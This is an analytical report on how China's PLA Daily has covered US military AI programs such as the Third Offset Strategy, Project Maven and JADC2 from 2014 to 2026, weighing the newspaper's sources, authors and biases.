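# How PLA Daily has portrayed United States military AI programs, 2014 to 2026

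## The newspaper and what its articles can show

PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*) is the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the country's armed forces. It is also a main outlet for Chinese military writing on artificial intelligence. It has regularly covered American programs since November 2014, when the Pentagon announced the Third Offset Strategy, an effort to regain a military lead through new technology. Later articles covered Project Maven, begun in 2017 to analyze drone video with AI, and Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), a plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network. The most recent major subject is the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026.

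How much these articles reveal about Chinese military thinking depends on who wrote them, which page they ran on, and where the writers got their facts.

### Who runs the paper and who writes in it

The paper first appeared on 1 January 1956. In February 2018 the military merged its publishing house with other military media into the PLA News Communication Centre, which sits under the Commission's Political Work Department. No independent board or outside regulator can overrule that chain of command, according to State Media Monitor's *People's Liberation Army Daily* (2026), a profile in a database of state-run media. The Centre employs serving soldiers and military civilians, who are all promoted through the military's personnel system. Military rules call for every squad to subscribe to the paper, so most of its circulation is institutional.

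Xi Jinping, who chairs the Commission, wrote to the paper for its seventieth anniversary at the end of 2025 and told its staff to keep to the correct political direction. In its social responsibility report for 2025, the paper classes international military reporting as public opinion guidance that supports China's political, diplomatic and military struggles, according to State Media Monitor's summary. By the paper's own account, its news about the Pentagon is therefore meant to do more than inform readers.

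Much of PLA Daily's writing on AI comes from people outside its newsroom. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organization RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) found that the paper published one or two articles a month between January 2024 and July 2025 on how AI can strengthen kill chains, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the damage. The writers worked in an air defense brigade of the Eastern Theater Command, a heavy combined-arms brigade, a provincial military district, the Academy of Military Sciences and two military universities.

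The newspaper's contributors vary considerably in standing. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng, 2025) discusses artificial general intelligence, meaning AI on a par with human intelligence. Both men belong to the joint operations college of the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. A brigade officer writing about algorithms can publish in the same newspaper, so a citation that gives only "PLA Daily" hides these differences in standing.

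### Pages that describe and pages that argue

The pages that matter for this subject are the foreign-military pages, which cover what other armed forces are buying, testing and announcing, and the theory pages, which carry arguments about what the PLA should do.

Researchers as well as reporters write about foreign forces in PLA Daily. The *Original Source* page, part of a collection of translated Chinese texts from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists a PLA Daily article on Russian military reform by a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences. The researcher described weaknesses that the war in Ukraine had exposed: limited battlefield awareness, underdeveloped weapons automation, and too few soldiers. The CSIS summary mentions no lesson for the PLA, though a Chinese officer could easily read the list as mistakes to avoid.

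The theory page is called Military Forum (*Junshi Luntan*). Its standing banner carries a directive from Xi, "Study military affairs, study war, study fighting". The page also runs a column on intelligentized warfare, which had passed seventy installments by April 2023. The issue of 7 May 2020 gives a fair idea of the page's range. One officer described the infantry of the future, and two authors complained that computerized wargames had become less useful than the old manual kind. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei (2020) listed the dangers of military AI in *管控好智能化风险* ("Keep the Risks of Intelligentization Under Control"). The longest essay, by Liu Weiqi, was about how to design future wars.

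Liu's essay uses the United States as theory-page articles usually do, as an example in an argument about China. It opens with the maxim that first-rate militaries design wars. Its examples are the Third Offset Strategy, which made autonomy and AI the foundation of a new military strategy; "mosaic warfare", an American idea for combining many small, cheap units in changing patterns; Russia's operations in Syria; and the PLA's own record in Korea. The essay ends by saying that, after the PLA's command reforms, its theater commands need their own designs for joint operations. Liu does not assess whether the Third Offset worked, and has some reason to make the Americans look more purposeful than they are, because the argument relies on them as an example.

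### Mechanized, informatized, intelligentized

Nearly all this writing assumes a sequence of three stages, which Stokes (2024) defines in *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, testimony to a commission of the US Congress. Mechanization means fielding modern platforms and equipment. Informatization means linking them to networks such as GPS. Intelligentization means bringing AI, along with big data, quantum computing and other new technologies, into the whole force.

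Wang and colleagues explain why each stage is supposed to need the one before. A mechanized army has enough modern weapons. An informatized army connects those weapons and collects data from them, but ends up with more data than its staff can handle. It then needs AI to manage the data, automate the weapons and speed up decisions. Informatized warfare relies on networks, sensors and precision weapons, while in intelligentized warfare AI shapes perception, decisions and the weapons themselves.

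The three stages overlap. In 2020 the Party leadership set a goal of developing them together by 2027, so the PLA is still finishing the earlier stages while it starts on the last. The paper's writers also draw the boundaries between them loosely. PLA Daily's *来一场作战指导理念创新的方法论革命* (2020), a Military Forum essay calling for a "methodological revolution" in how commanders think about operations, contrasts only two eras. It describes mechanized war as decided by control of the sea, the air and the land, and expects informatized war to be decided by control of information, cognition and intelligence. It therefore places the struggle over machine intelligence in the informatized era. Liu's essay, published nine days later, has "informatized war" in its title and AI among its main American examples.

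The scheme also affects how writers see the competition with the United States. If war moves through stages, an army that is behind in one stage may get ahead by entering the next one early, an idea known in Chinese writing as leapfrog development. Wang and colleagues conclude that the PLA sees the AI era as a rare historic chance to leapfrog the United States. That is an American reading of a broad body of Chinese texts, and individual PLA Daily articles need not share it. A writer who describes the Pentagon as already far along in intelligentization is suggesting, less optimistically, that the PLA may be losing its chance to get ahead.

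### Three questions for every article

It helps to ask the same three questions of each text: what the writer says the United States is doing, how the writer describes the contest (for example, as a race, a gap to close, an opening or a trap), and what the writer says the PLA should do in response.

A PLA Daily commentary from April 2026 briefly answers all three questions. Liu Zhen's South China Morning Post article, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, reports that the commentator described the US-Israeli campaign against Iran as the first use of AI across the entire cycle of operations. The commentator said that AI-driven warfare had reached a "turning point" and that the PLA should therefore speed up its own integration of AI.

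Other articles answer only one or two. Xu and Yang do not mention the United States or name any American program, but they do have a definite view of the contest. They write that AI systems are not yet robust or predictable, but that no great power dares risk falling behind, so all of them press on with steps that look dangerous. They call this a prisoner's dilemma, the standard case in game theory in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off. Beyond the title, they say almost nothing about what the PLA should do.

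The third question can also have opposite answers, because a writer may describe an American network so that the PLA will build one or so that it will learn to break one. Respectful coverage of a US system is compatible with either aim. Stokes describes a PLA concept for attacking such networks, called "multidomain precision warfare", which assumes that the networks behind American power also create dependencies and that an attacker can target the links instead of the ships and tanks.

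### What Lim counted

The largest count of PLA Daily's writing on AI is in Lim's *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026). Lim collected more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026, or about 17,000 a year, and drew from them a subset of roughly 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control.

Lim searched the full text of every article for Chinese keywords on those three subjects, then used combinations of terms and nearby phrases to identify particular themes. Neither human coders nor an automated classifier assigned the categories. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if its wording explicitly placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human commander. Phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop" would qualify.

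AI-related articles rose about 2.6-fold, from 967 in 2018 to 2,513 in 2025. Lim's count of articles asserting the human commander's final authority rose about 3.4-fold over the same period, from 45 to 153. If all of these articles are also in the AI-related group, their share of it rose from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent.

Lim concludes that growing enthusiasm for AI has not crowded out the message, and the numbers support that. They are weaker evidence that the paper's writers have become more insistent. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same years, so a 3.4-fold rise is only slightly faster than one would expect. The 2018 figure of 45 is also small, so a dozen articles more or less would noticeably change the ratio. More than nine in ten of the AI-related articles from 2025 contain no such statement.

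The total of 2,513 AI-related articles in 2025 comes to nearly seven a day, while Wang and colleagues found one or two a month that discuss AI and kill chains. The two studies looked for different things, but a full-text search probably also picks up many reports that mention AI only in passing, and far fewer argue at length about how AI changes war.

These counts do not measure how PLA Daily portrays the United States. Lim's search terms cover AI, command and party control. The AI total would count an admiring article on Project Maven, a hostile one and a report on a Chinese brigade's new drones equally. Even the human-authority count could include an article about the Pentagon's rules on keeping a human in the loop. Finding out what the writers think of American programs requires reading the articles, as Takagi (2025) did with more than 370 from PLA Daily for *Is the PLA Overestimating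 the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*

### How far the evidence goes

Nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorization, so Lim argues that its articles can establish the position the institution has "repeatedly authorized, endorsed, and declined to revise", but not what individual officers privately believe. On this view, a claim repeated for years under many bylines is stronger evidence than one striking essay. Even a repeated claim may not match what the leadership does. Lim's example is that PLA Daily kept insisting that experienced commanders are irreplaceable while Xi's purges removed five of the six men he had appointed to the Commission in 2022.

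Coverage of American programs has a further weakness because its facts often come from American sources. In February 2021, China National Defense News (2021), PLA Daily's sister paper from the same publishing house, reported on its international page on an AI partnership between the Pentagon and the armed forces of allied and friendly countries. The report credits the US outlet Defense News and quotes the Pentagon official in charge of international AI policy and an analyst at a Washington think tank. The Chinese editors' visible addition is a subheading about going all out to rope in allies, using a Chinese verb that suggests courting people for one's own advantage. An article like this is decent evidence of what Chinese military editors thought worth passing on and how they wanted readers to see it, but it adds little to Defense News as evidence about the American program. If a Pentagon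 official exaggerated, the Chinese report repeats the exaggeration, and a Western analyst who then cites that report as independent confirmation is relying on the same official's claim.

Omissions are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues note that news and opinion pieces put more weight on political correctness than academic studies do, and may leave out weaknesses the Party would find inconvenient. They also found that PLA publications paid little attention to escalation or to AI escaping human control, and they say they cannot tell why. PLA writers may lack interest, or the discussion may take place in classified journals. But Rong and Hu's essay appeared in January 2025, within the period that Wang and colleagues reviewed. In it, Rong and Hu warn that AGI could reward whoever strikes first, and they question whether humans could control such a system at all. Wang and colleagues may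 be right that the subject received little attention overall, but the essay shows that it was not off limits.

A signed article is also not doctrine. The PLA sets out how it will fight in operational regulations, which it revises through a slow, formal process. *The PLA's Forthcoming Fifth-Generation Operational Regulations* traces part of one revision. The General Staff Department opened a military-wide discussion in July 2014 to prepare for it, and by February 2016 experts had approved a new book from the Academy of Military Science as a "cornerstone" for the work. An essay in Military Forum goes through no comparable process. Editorials, however, give the leadership's line. For example, an editorial of September 2026 promised that the expulsion of top generals would promote the military's "purity and honour", as The New Indian Express reported in *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated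 political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). From a signed essay, one can safely infer only that the editors found the argument acceptable. Rong and Hu had high rank, a full page and an obviously important subject, but their English translator found no visible follow-up to the essay in the PLA's later writing on AI.

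## 2014 to 2019: the Third Offset Strategy and the start of Project Maven

On 15 November 2014, US Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced a plan to "sustain and advance America's military dominance for the 21st century". He admitted that the Pentagon no longer had exclusive access to some of the most advanced technology, according to *America's Third Offset Strategy* (2016). Officials called the plan the Third Offset because the United States had twice before used technology to cancel out an opponent's strengths, first with nuclear weapons and later with stealth, precision weapons and information technology. By 2014 the second advantage was shrinking. Sadler (2016), in *Fast Followers, Learning Machines, and the Third Offset Strategy*, names competitors' parity in precision munitions as one of the trends forcing the Pentagon to rethink how it fights.

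Robert Work, Hagel's deputy, supplied much of the detail. In London in September 2015, he told an audience that the strategy would rest on "increased human-machine collaboration and combat-teaming" (Defense News, *Human-Machine Collaboration Could Be Key to Offset Strategy*, 2015). Collaboration means that a machine helps a person decide, while combat teaming means that people and uncrewed systems fight together. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of the PLA and AI for a Washington think tank, lists all of Work's building blocks: learning machines, the two kinds of human-machine cooperation, machine assistance for individual soldiers, and autonomous weapons, all joined in one network.

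Some Americans doubted that the Third Offset would work. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, describes it as still largely a technology strategy and questions whether AI and autonomy would give the United States a lasting advantage. Chinese military writers shared this doubt and found it encouraging.

### Pang Hongliang and the first readings

On 28 January 2016 PLA Daily published "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn" by Pang Hongliang, a professor at the National Defense University. Kania cites the article to support her statement that PLA researchers "closely tracked" the Third Offset. Her note, which English-language readers depend on, gives the title, the date and Pang's post but does not quote the article.

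The note is reasonable evidence that Pang discussed the American strategy, but it does not show which US documents Pang used or how much of the argument depended on them. According to Kania, Pang had been writing about the central idea, intelligentized war, since at least the early 2000s and had published a book on it then, more than a decade before Hagel's speech. The Third Offset probably gave Pang a strong new example to support that idea.

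China's leaders were already worried about falling behind before Hagel's announcement. About eleven weeks earlier, Xi Jinping had called for military innovation to close the gap with the United States as quickly as possible.

Six weeks after Pang's article, AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go. Kania thinks this match shaped the PLA's ideas about AI more deeply than any war had. It prompted high-level seminars, and PLA Daily was still discussing it in June 2017, when Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao asked in the paper whether AI could replace commanders and compared the Go board to a battlefield and the player to a general. The American example that most impressed Chinese officers was therefore commercial, which was consistent with Hagel's admission.

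Some commentary was more cautious about AI. In September 2017, Li Renbo and Huang Jin published "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence" on China Military Online, the PLA's news website. Kania cites it for the view that AI is not all-powerful and that the PLA should choose applications that fit real military needs.

### Human-machine cooperation, copied or adapted

PLA Daily carried at least two articles on AI and war on 17 October 2018. In one, You Guangrong predicted that AI would deeply change the face of warfare. Lu Zhisheng wrote the other, "The Typical Style of Intelligentized Operations: Human-Machine Cooperation!" Kania's notes again give only the title and date, but the title's key term, *renji xietong*, is very close to the "human-machine collaboration" that Work had promised three years earlier.

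Kania found that PLA writers used several overlapping terms for this idea, including human-machine coordination, fusion and hybrid intelligence. She judged that they had mostly adapted the concepts from American writing, without necessarily defining them clearly.

Iida (2020), a Japanese study titled *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* ("The Military Impact of AI as Seen by the PLA"), draws mainly on PLA Daily articles. In the writing it surveys, AI and the commander make decisions together, each making up for the other's weaknesses, while crewed and uncrewed platforms fight side by side. This almost exactly matches Work's two kinds of cooperation. But the Chinese writers also describe a war in which drones do most of the fighting at the front and people withdraw to the rear to direct it, and they extend the battlefield to the "cognitive domain", meaning the minds of national leaders and commanders.

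Kania ends *Battlefield Singularity* by asking how far the PLA's concepts would converge with or diverge from American ones. Chinese theorists had already borrowed much by then, including the American distinction between a human "in the loop", who approves each action, and one "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. They also studied Deep Green, a program from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that tried in the mid-2000s to predict how a battle would develop and suggest options to the commander. Hu Xiaofeng, a wargaming specialist who later wrote about AGI in PLA Daily, analyzed the program at length.

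Kania nevertheless expected the two militaries to diverge, for three main reasons:

- The PLA showed particular interest in using AI for command decisions, simulation and training, while the Americans seemed to be concentrating on narrower, more immediate tasks.
- Senior PLA officers tended to keep decisions to themselves and sometimes bypassed the chain of command to direct small units. AI might appeal to them as a way around subordinates they did not trust, although the same habit could make them reluctant to hand decisions to a machine.
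- Some PLA writers expected combat to become too fast for human thought, a point they called a "singularity" on the battlefield. American officials were then insisting that people would always control lethal force.

The last of these is the weakest. Kania's main description of the singularity cites a single article, which Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published on China Military Online in March 2016. Two and a half years later, Lu's title referred to people and machines working together, much as Work had.

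Chinese writers seem to have adapted American ideas during these years. Their vocabulary of teaming was largely American, but they fitted it into their own theory of successive stages of war, which Pang had been extending to AI long before the Pentagon's announcement.

### Maven and "algorithmic warfare"

Robert Work signed the Department of Defense memorandum that created Project Maven, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, on 26 April 2017. He wrote that the department had taken only "tentative steps" in AI and needed to "move much faster". Maven's first job was to automate part of the analysis of drone video, and the Pentagon hoped to have an algorithm working in a war zone by the end of the year. Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, said the broader aim was to turn the department's huge store of data into usable intelligence. He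 was speaking at an event that drew more than 300 people from companies and universities, according to Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges*.

PLA Daily's coverage of Project Maven's launch is much harder to trace than its interest in the Third Offset. Kania, writing seven months after the launch, uses Maven in her comparison of the two militaries as an example of the American preference for limited, urgent missions, but she reports no Chinese reaction to it there. The name "algorithmic warfare" would have appealed to writers looking for signs of a new stage of war, though the program itself was much more modest.

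In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Maven, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The protest was relevant to Chinese officers, who were already comparing how easily each country's military could use civilian technology. PLA officers and academics wanted closer military-civil fusion, a national policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian industry and the armed forces. Kania had warned that parts of the US technology industry might refuse to work with the Pentagon, while China's system could give the PLA easier access to commercial AI. She added that Chinese companies might sometimes be reluctant too, and that the PLA had usually preferred to buy from state defense firms.

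The Pentagon meanwhile tried to spread AI beyond Project Maven. It set up the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June 2018 and in February 2019 published a summary of its first AI strategy, dated 2018.

On 19 January 2019, PLA Daily published an article by Li Minghai, a senior colonel at the National Defense University, on how AI wins wars. The Washington Times (2019) quoted it at length in English. Li argued that the main contest in war was moving from "systems confrontation" to "algorithms competition". He wrote that the side with better algorithms would process data faster, see through the confusion of battle and predict how the fighting would develop. It could then act before its opponent, and Li wrote openly of "pre-emptive attacks".

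Li may have taken the emphasis on algorithms from Maven's official name, but the published quotations do not mention Maven or any other American program. The only battle they describe is a Russian assault in Syria in late 2015, which Li presented as the first fought mainly by robots. Li was not very strict about separating existing weapons from imagined ones. He also described a beetle-sized drone that scans a soldier's face and pierces the skull, which closely resembles the fictional weapon in *Slaughterbots*, a short film that campaigners against autonomous weapons had released in November 2017.

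The Washington Times gave a signed essay too much authority by presenting it as an outline of how the PLA "plans to deploy" AI. In *The “Algorithm Game” and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, Wang and Dotson (2019) treat Li's phrase more carefully, as a new theoretical term from a prominent teacher. They connect it with "war control", the PLA's interest in managing how a conflict begins and escalates.

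### The case for leapfrogging

Li had set out a broader strategic argument in February 2018, in *用智能化应对网络空间战* ("Answer Cyberspace Warfare with Intelligentization") (Li Minghai 2018). He published it on Huanqiu, the website of the Global Times, a nationalist newspaper belonging to the Party's People's Daily, rather than in PLA Daily. The short essay states the leapfrog argument unusually clearly.

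Li begins by calling the US military the "front-runner" in intelligentized warfare. He writes that the Third Offset puts AI into the Pentagon's combat networks, strengthens American deterrence and creates the rules for winning the next war. He also accuses Washington of presenting itself as a victim of cyberattacks in its latest strategy documents so that it can extend its lead.

Li writes that the lead is dangerous because a military that misjudges where technology is going could face a "technological generation gap", and with it a national security crisis. Kania found the same fear in a *China Military Science* account of a 2016 workshop on AlphaGo. The PLA had already failed to keep up when information technology transformed warfare.

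In the third step, Li presents the danger as an opportunity and urges the PLA to try "overtaking on the bend", a motor-racing image for leapfrog development. The phrase was already common. PLA Daily had used it in the title of a June 2016 article on defense technology. In March 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the Central Military Commission's science and technology commission, used it with a warning that "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!"

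Li concludes that the PLA should look beyond the next generation of information technology and pursue AI that helps commanders decide, automates the whole kill chain, and combines people and machines in new equipment. In the second category he also includes attacks on an enemy's beliefs, which he calls "cultural cold war" and "political genetic modification".

Li's argument is weakest where it moves from danger to opportunity. If the Americans are already writing the rules of the next war, they have a head start, and Li gives almost no reason why they should lose it.

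Kania argues that the United States had been the clear first mover in networks, stealth and precision weapons, but that private companies were now producing most of the advances in AI, and China had strong companies of its own. In her June 2017 essay *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, she pointed to the huge datasets held by firms such as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. But video of shoppers and commuters does not train a system to recognize a camouflaged missile launcher, and she noted in a later report that the PLA might struggle to collect and share the military data it needed.

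She also cites the Soviet Union as an earlier example of a rival with worse technology but better ideas. Soviet theorists were the first to understand how sensors and precision weapons could combine into what they called a "reconnaissance-strike complex". But the example is at least as strong an argument against leapfrogging, because the Americans had the better technology and their military went on to dominate that era of warfare.

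The argument also requires a new stage of war to have arrived, and PLA Daily's writers were not sure that it had. A Military Forum essay in June 2019 argued that a new form of war exists only when equipment, organization and methods of fighting have each changed fundamentally, one after another (PLA Daily, 2019). Equipment matters most, but by this standard the PLA could not leapfrog other militaries by buying AI while keeping its old organization. The essay judged that the world was still moving toward the advanced stage of informatized war, with increasingly obvious intelligentized features.

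In 2021, the PLA still had no agreed definition of intelligentization and no formal plan for it, according to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, an analysis by CSBA, a Washington defense think tank.

### Each side cites the other

Meanwhile, American officials used foreign progress to justify their own programs. Work's Maven memorandum begins with the need to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". Shanahan called it hubris to assume that potential adversaries were less innovative. In its AI strategy summary of February 2019, the Pentagon named China and Russia as major investors in military AI.

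The alarm went both ways. According to an analysis from the Hoover Institution, early steps toward a US national AI strategy appear to have increased Beijing's fear of falling behind. In July 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American worries about that ambition then strengthened calls for a US strategy, and the White House launched an AI initiative in February 2019. Xi's well-publicized enthusiasm for AI also caused concern abroad, as described in Jamestown Foundation's *A Smarter Battlefield?*

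This weakens the claim that the American lead was about to become a generational gap, because Li relied on what the Third Offset was supposed to achieve. The Pentagon had good reason to make the strategy sound formidable, both to deter China and to win money from Congress. The United States could still have been ahead, as Kania judged it was in 2017 despite thinking that China might well overtake it.

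The Pentagon was considerably less advanced in AI than Chinese readers would have thought from Li's description of the "front-runner." Allen (2017), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* eight months after Maven began, reported that Pentagon leaders had complained for years about how far the US military and spy agencies lagged behind commercial AI. Shanahan was still describing Maven as the spark that might lead the rest of the department to use AI.

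## 2020 to 2024: joint command networks and the 2023 AI strategy

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the plan to link the sensors and weapons of all the US military services, was far more ambitious than Project Maven's first task.

Suppose an Air Force jet detects an enemy ship. The jet sends its data over a network to a store that all the services share. Software compares the data with reports from satellites and radars to identify the ship and work out where it is going. It then recommends a weapon that can reach the ship in time, such as an Army rocket launcher on a nearby island. A commander approves the strike, and the order travels back over the same network. DKI APCSS (2026), a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, describes the aim as the ability to "sense, make sense, and act" at the speed of modern war.

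Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin signed the JADC2 strategy in mid-May 2021, and the Pentagon announced it in June, according to Munoz (2021). Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the implementation plan on 15 March 2022. The classified plan sets milestones and names the organizations responsible for meeting them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Announces Classified JADC2 Implementation Plan, Unclassified Strategy*. A public summary of the strategy, released on 17 March, presents JADC2 as an approach that "transcends any single capability, platform, or system", which C4ISRNET (2022) reasonably called more a philosophy than a technology.

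### PLA Daily's doubts about the network

Only a few of PLA Daily's articles on JADC2 are easy to trace. The most informative appeared on the newspaper's foreign-military page on 7 May 2020, a year before Austin signed the JADC2 strategy. In it, Li Mengyuan and Zheng Dazhuang of the War Research Institute of the Academy of Military Sciences call the American concept "all-domain warfare" and treat JADC2 as the command system it needs.

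Li and Zheng write that the Americans want the concept for great-power competition. In their account, US planners fear that an equally strong opponent will attack in space, in cyberspace and across the electromagnetic spectrum at once, restricting what American forces can do at sea and in the air. They write that the planners therefore want to combine the services so closely that strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. Li and Zheng never name China as the opponent, but most of their readers would have understood that China was meant.

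Li and Zheng take American progress seriously. In December 2019 the US Air Force tested a system that let F-22 and F-35 jets, a Navy destroyer, an Army rocket launcher and a radar share one picture of the battlefield, and it planned to repeat such tests every four months. The Army had built an experimental force of more than 1,500 people around an artillery brigade. Li and Zheng repeat, without questioning it, an American general's claim that this force had turned the tide in at least ten exercises or wargames.

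Li and Zheng are much more skeptical about putting the concept into practice, which they think is still a long way off. They argue that in a real conflict, data would multiply quickly and much of it would be redundant or false, so the network would need enough bandwidth to carry it and some way of telling what was true. In their account, American joint commands were still organized mainly around the separate services, which also tended to buy their equipment separately and would put their own forces ahead of joint ones when money was short. Li and Zheng add that many American service members do not take "invisible" data and communications seriously enough.

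Li and Zheng report that space systems supply 95 percent of the US military's reconnaissance intelligence, 90 percent of its communications, and all of its navigation and weather data. They use these figures to explain why the Pentagon is investing in space. They do not call this dependence a weakness, and they propose no countermeasures, including attacks on satellites. They end by asking whether the concept could lead to all-out or nuclear war.

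Some of the skepticism may come from American sources, which may well explain why Chinese officers and American lawmakers both complain about service rivalry. Li and Zheng open with a US Government Accountability Office report on problems in the Air Force's system and also cite the Congressional Research Service. Nearly three years later, C4ISRNET (2023) reported that American lawmakers and outside experts were still worried about cost and coordination among the services.

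In a shorter article on the same page, Wen Yu warned readers not to dismiss the concept as just a new name for "multi-domain battle", the US Army idea from which it had grown. The Joint Staff was now developing the concept for the whole military rather than one service, with large, high-technology wars over the next 20 to 30 years in mind.

Other writers in the Chinese military press had raised similar doubts before Li and Zheng. *Chinese Views of All-Domain Operations* (Solen, 2020) examines articles that PLA Daily and China National Defense News had published about the American concepts since 2017. In the first article, Mu Xiaoming accused the US Army of promoting multi-domain battle to get more money. Most of the writers thought the Americans would struggle to carry out their plans, and several blamed rivalry between the services. Wu Zhonghe and Zhu Xiaoning thought this rivalry would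 instead help, because each service would push the concept forward to secure a place in it.

Solen found no countermeasures in any of these articles. He suggests that the PLA did not yet see much of a threat, but says officers may have discussed countermeasures privately. Another possible reason is that the newspaper usually prints advice to the PLA on its theory page. One week after Li and Zheng's article, Chen Wenchao and Wen Xiaopeng used that page to describe how dispersed units could share targeting data and then "decapitate" and "dismember" an opponent's system. They were explaining how the PLA should seize ground and, according to Solen's summary, did not mention JADC2, though an American network would be an obvious target for these methods.

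### Mosaic warfare in the Chinese journals

Mosaic warfare is partly meant to withstand that kind of attack. Because its small units can regroup after losses, an enemy has trouble finding one link whose loss would disable the rest. CSBA's *Mosaic Warfare* proposes using AI and autonomous systems to make this possible. PLA Daily mentioned the idea in Liu Weiqi's essay on designing wars, but the more detailed Chinese discussions appeared in specialist journals.

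In one of these journals, Dai Mengyuan (2024) explains mosaic warfare as a way of using complexity to defeat certainty, in which the force keeps scattering and regrouping so that the opponent's countermeasures stop working. *Analysis of Combat Concept of "Mosaic Warfare" and Countermeasures*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, treats it as a practical problem for the PLA. The lead authors, who work at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, expect mosaic warfare to make it harder to protect targets, control the electromagnetic spectrum and avoid surprise. Unlike Li and Zheng's article, theirs includes countermeasures, which suggests that PLA officers could discuss them openly, at least in a technical journal.

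Over time, the journals also treated JADC2 more as a working program. Hou Na and Zhang Rui (2024), economists in Beijing, analyzed the Pentagon's spending on it and judged that it had already produced some results, despite continuing problems. Shan Hongchang and Wu Lin (2025), of the National Defense University's joint operations college, divided it into 14 capabilities and described it as a way of advancing the Third Offset Strategy. Neither article appeared in PLA Daily, so they cannot show that the newspaper's portrayal of JADC2 had changed.

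### Building a network and breaking one

PLA Daily's theory page recommended something that looked a lot like JADC2 three months before Li and Zheng explained the American version. A Military Forum essay on 11 February 2020 called for combining data from satellites, drones, underwater sensors and electronic surveillance into one picture covering every domain. Its author wrote that informatized war keeps a human in the loop, whereas intelligentized war puts "data in the loop", and that the side controlling the data would have the advantage.

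Speed was the usual reason for wanting such a network. On 18 May 2021 a contributor to PLA Daily wrote that the time needed to observe, decide and act had fallen from about three days in the 1991 Gulf War to three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, the contributor added, armed drones had brought it close to zero. The contributor concluded that commanders who relied on experience alone would be too slow.

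The last step in this series is misleading. A drone that carries its own missiles can find and hit a target without passing data to anyone else, so its speed proves very little about a network like JADC2, whose hardest task is moving data between different services' machines.

An essay in PLA Daily on 18 March 2021 predicted that AI would sort through drone, sensor and internet data to identify the core of an enemy's command system, which precision weapons would then destroy. Its American example was the search for Osama bin Laden, which the author credited to big-data analysis. This overstates the role of big data, since the CIA found bin Laden's house by following a courier.

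Western analysts call an attempt to paralyze an enemy in this way "system destruction warfare". Multidomain precision warfare, which Stokes described, is a related concept, but it also requires the PLA to build its own network. Exovera's *The PLA's Use of Multi-Domain Mesh Networks* (2025) describes a plan to connect army, navy and air force communications through linked networks in space, in the air, on the ground and at sea.

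C4ISRNET reported in January 2023 that US officials saw this concept as driven by a need to counter JADC2. But the senior defense official it quotes says only that the PLA wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in "an adversary's operational system" to make it collapse, which could describe a plan against any modern military. The official does not cite a Chinese text that names JADC2 as the reason for the concept.

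The PLA could have developed multidomain precision warfare in direct reply to JADC2. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on Chinese military power, the PLA first mentioned the concept in 2021, at least a year after PLA Daily began covering JADC2. But the two main ideas behind it are older. Xi Jinping told the PLA Army to become an "all-domain" force on December 31, 2015, and more than 400 people attended a seminar on the subject in October 2016, the month in which the US Army published its first paper on multi-domain battle. Solen thinks it unlikely that the PLA held the seminar merely in reaction to that paper.

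*Command Confrontation* (Kania, 2025) traces the PLA's interest in attacking networks further back, to the Gulf War and NATO's 1999 campaign over Kosovo, which showed Chinese officers how powerful a networked military could be and how much it depended on its connections. The PLA then invested in cyber and electronic warfare. RAND published *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (Engstrom, 2018) three years before the Pentagon had a JADC2 strategy.

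China also influenced American planning. Kikuchi Shigeo argues in a Japanese study of JADC2 that American planners developed it because they expected China to attack their command systems in a war over Taiwan. In October 2020 the US military tested its existing plans in a wargame about such a war, and General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later said the plans had "failed miserably". The evidence therefore better supports the view that the two militaries have long influenced each other than the claim that China invented multidomain precision warfare to answer JADC2.

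Depending on networks also makes the PLA vulnerable to attacks on them. Kania thinks Chinese planners have prepared for this with backup systems and an extensive underground fiber-optic network. But Zhang Qianyi, writing in PLA Daily in September 2018, listed weak information infrastructure among the obstacles to all-domain operations by the PLA. Solen noticed another gap in the PLA Daily articles he read on all-domain operations, which described using technology to keep everyone coordinated. American planners expected junior commanders to act on their own initiative when communications failed. One PLA brigade had begun trying the American style of command by April 2020.

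### The 2023 strategy and Replicator

In November 2023 the Pentagon published its Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy, which replaced its 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy. The new strategy treated good data as the foundation for everything else and aimed to spread AI across the whole department. Its intended results included better awareness of the battlefield and faster kill chains, which JADC2 was also meant to produce.

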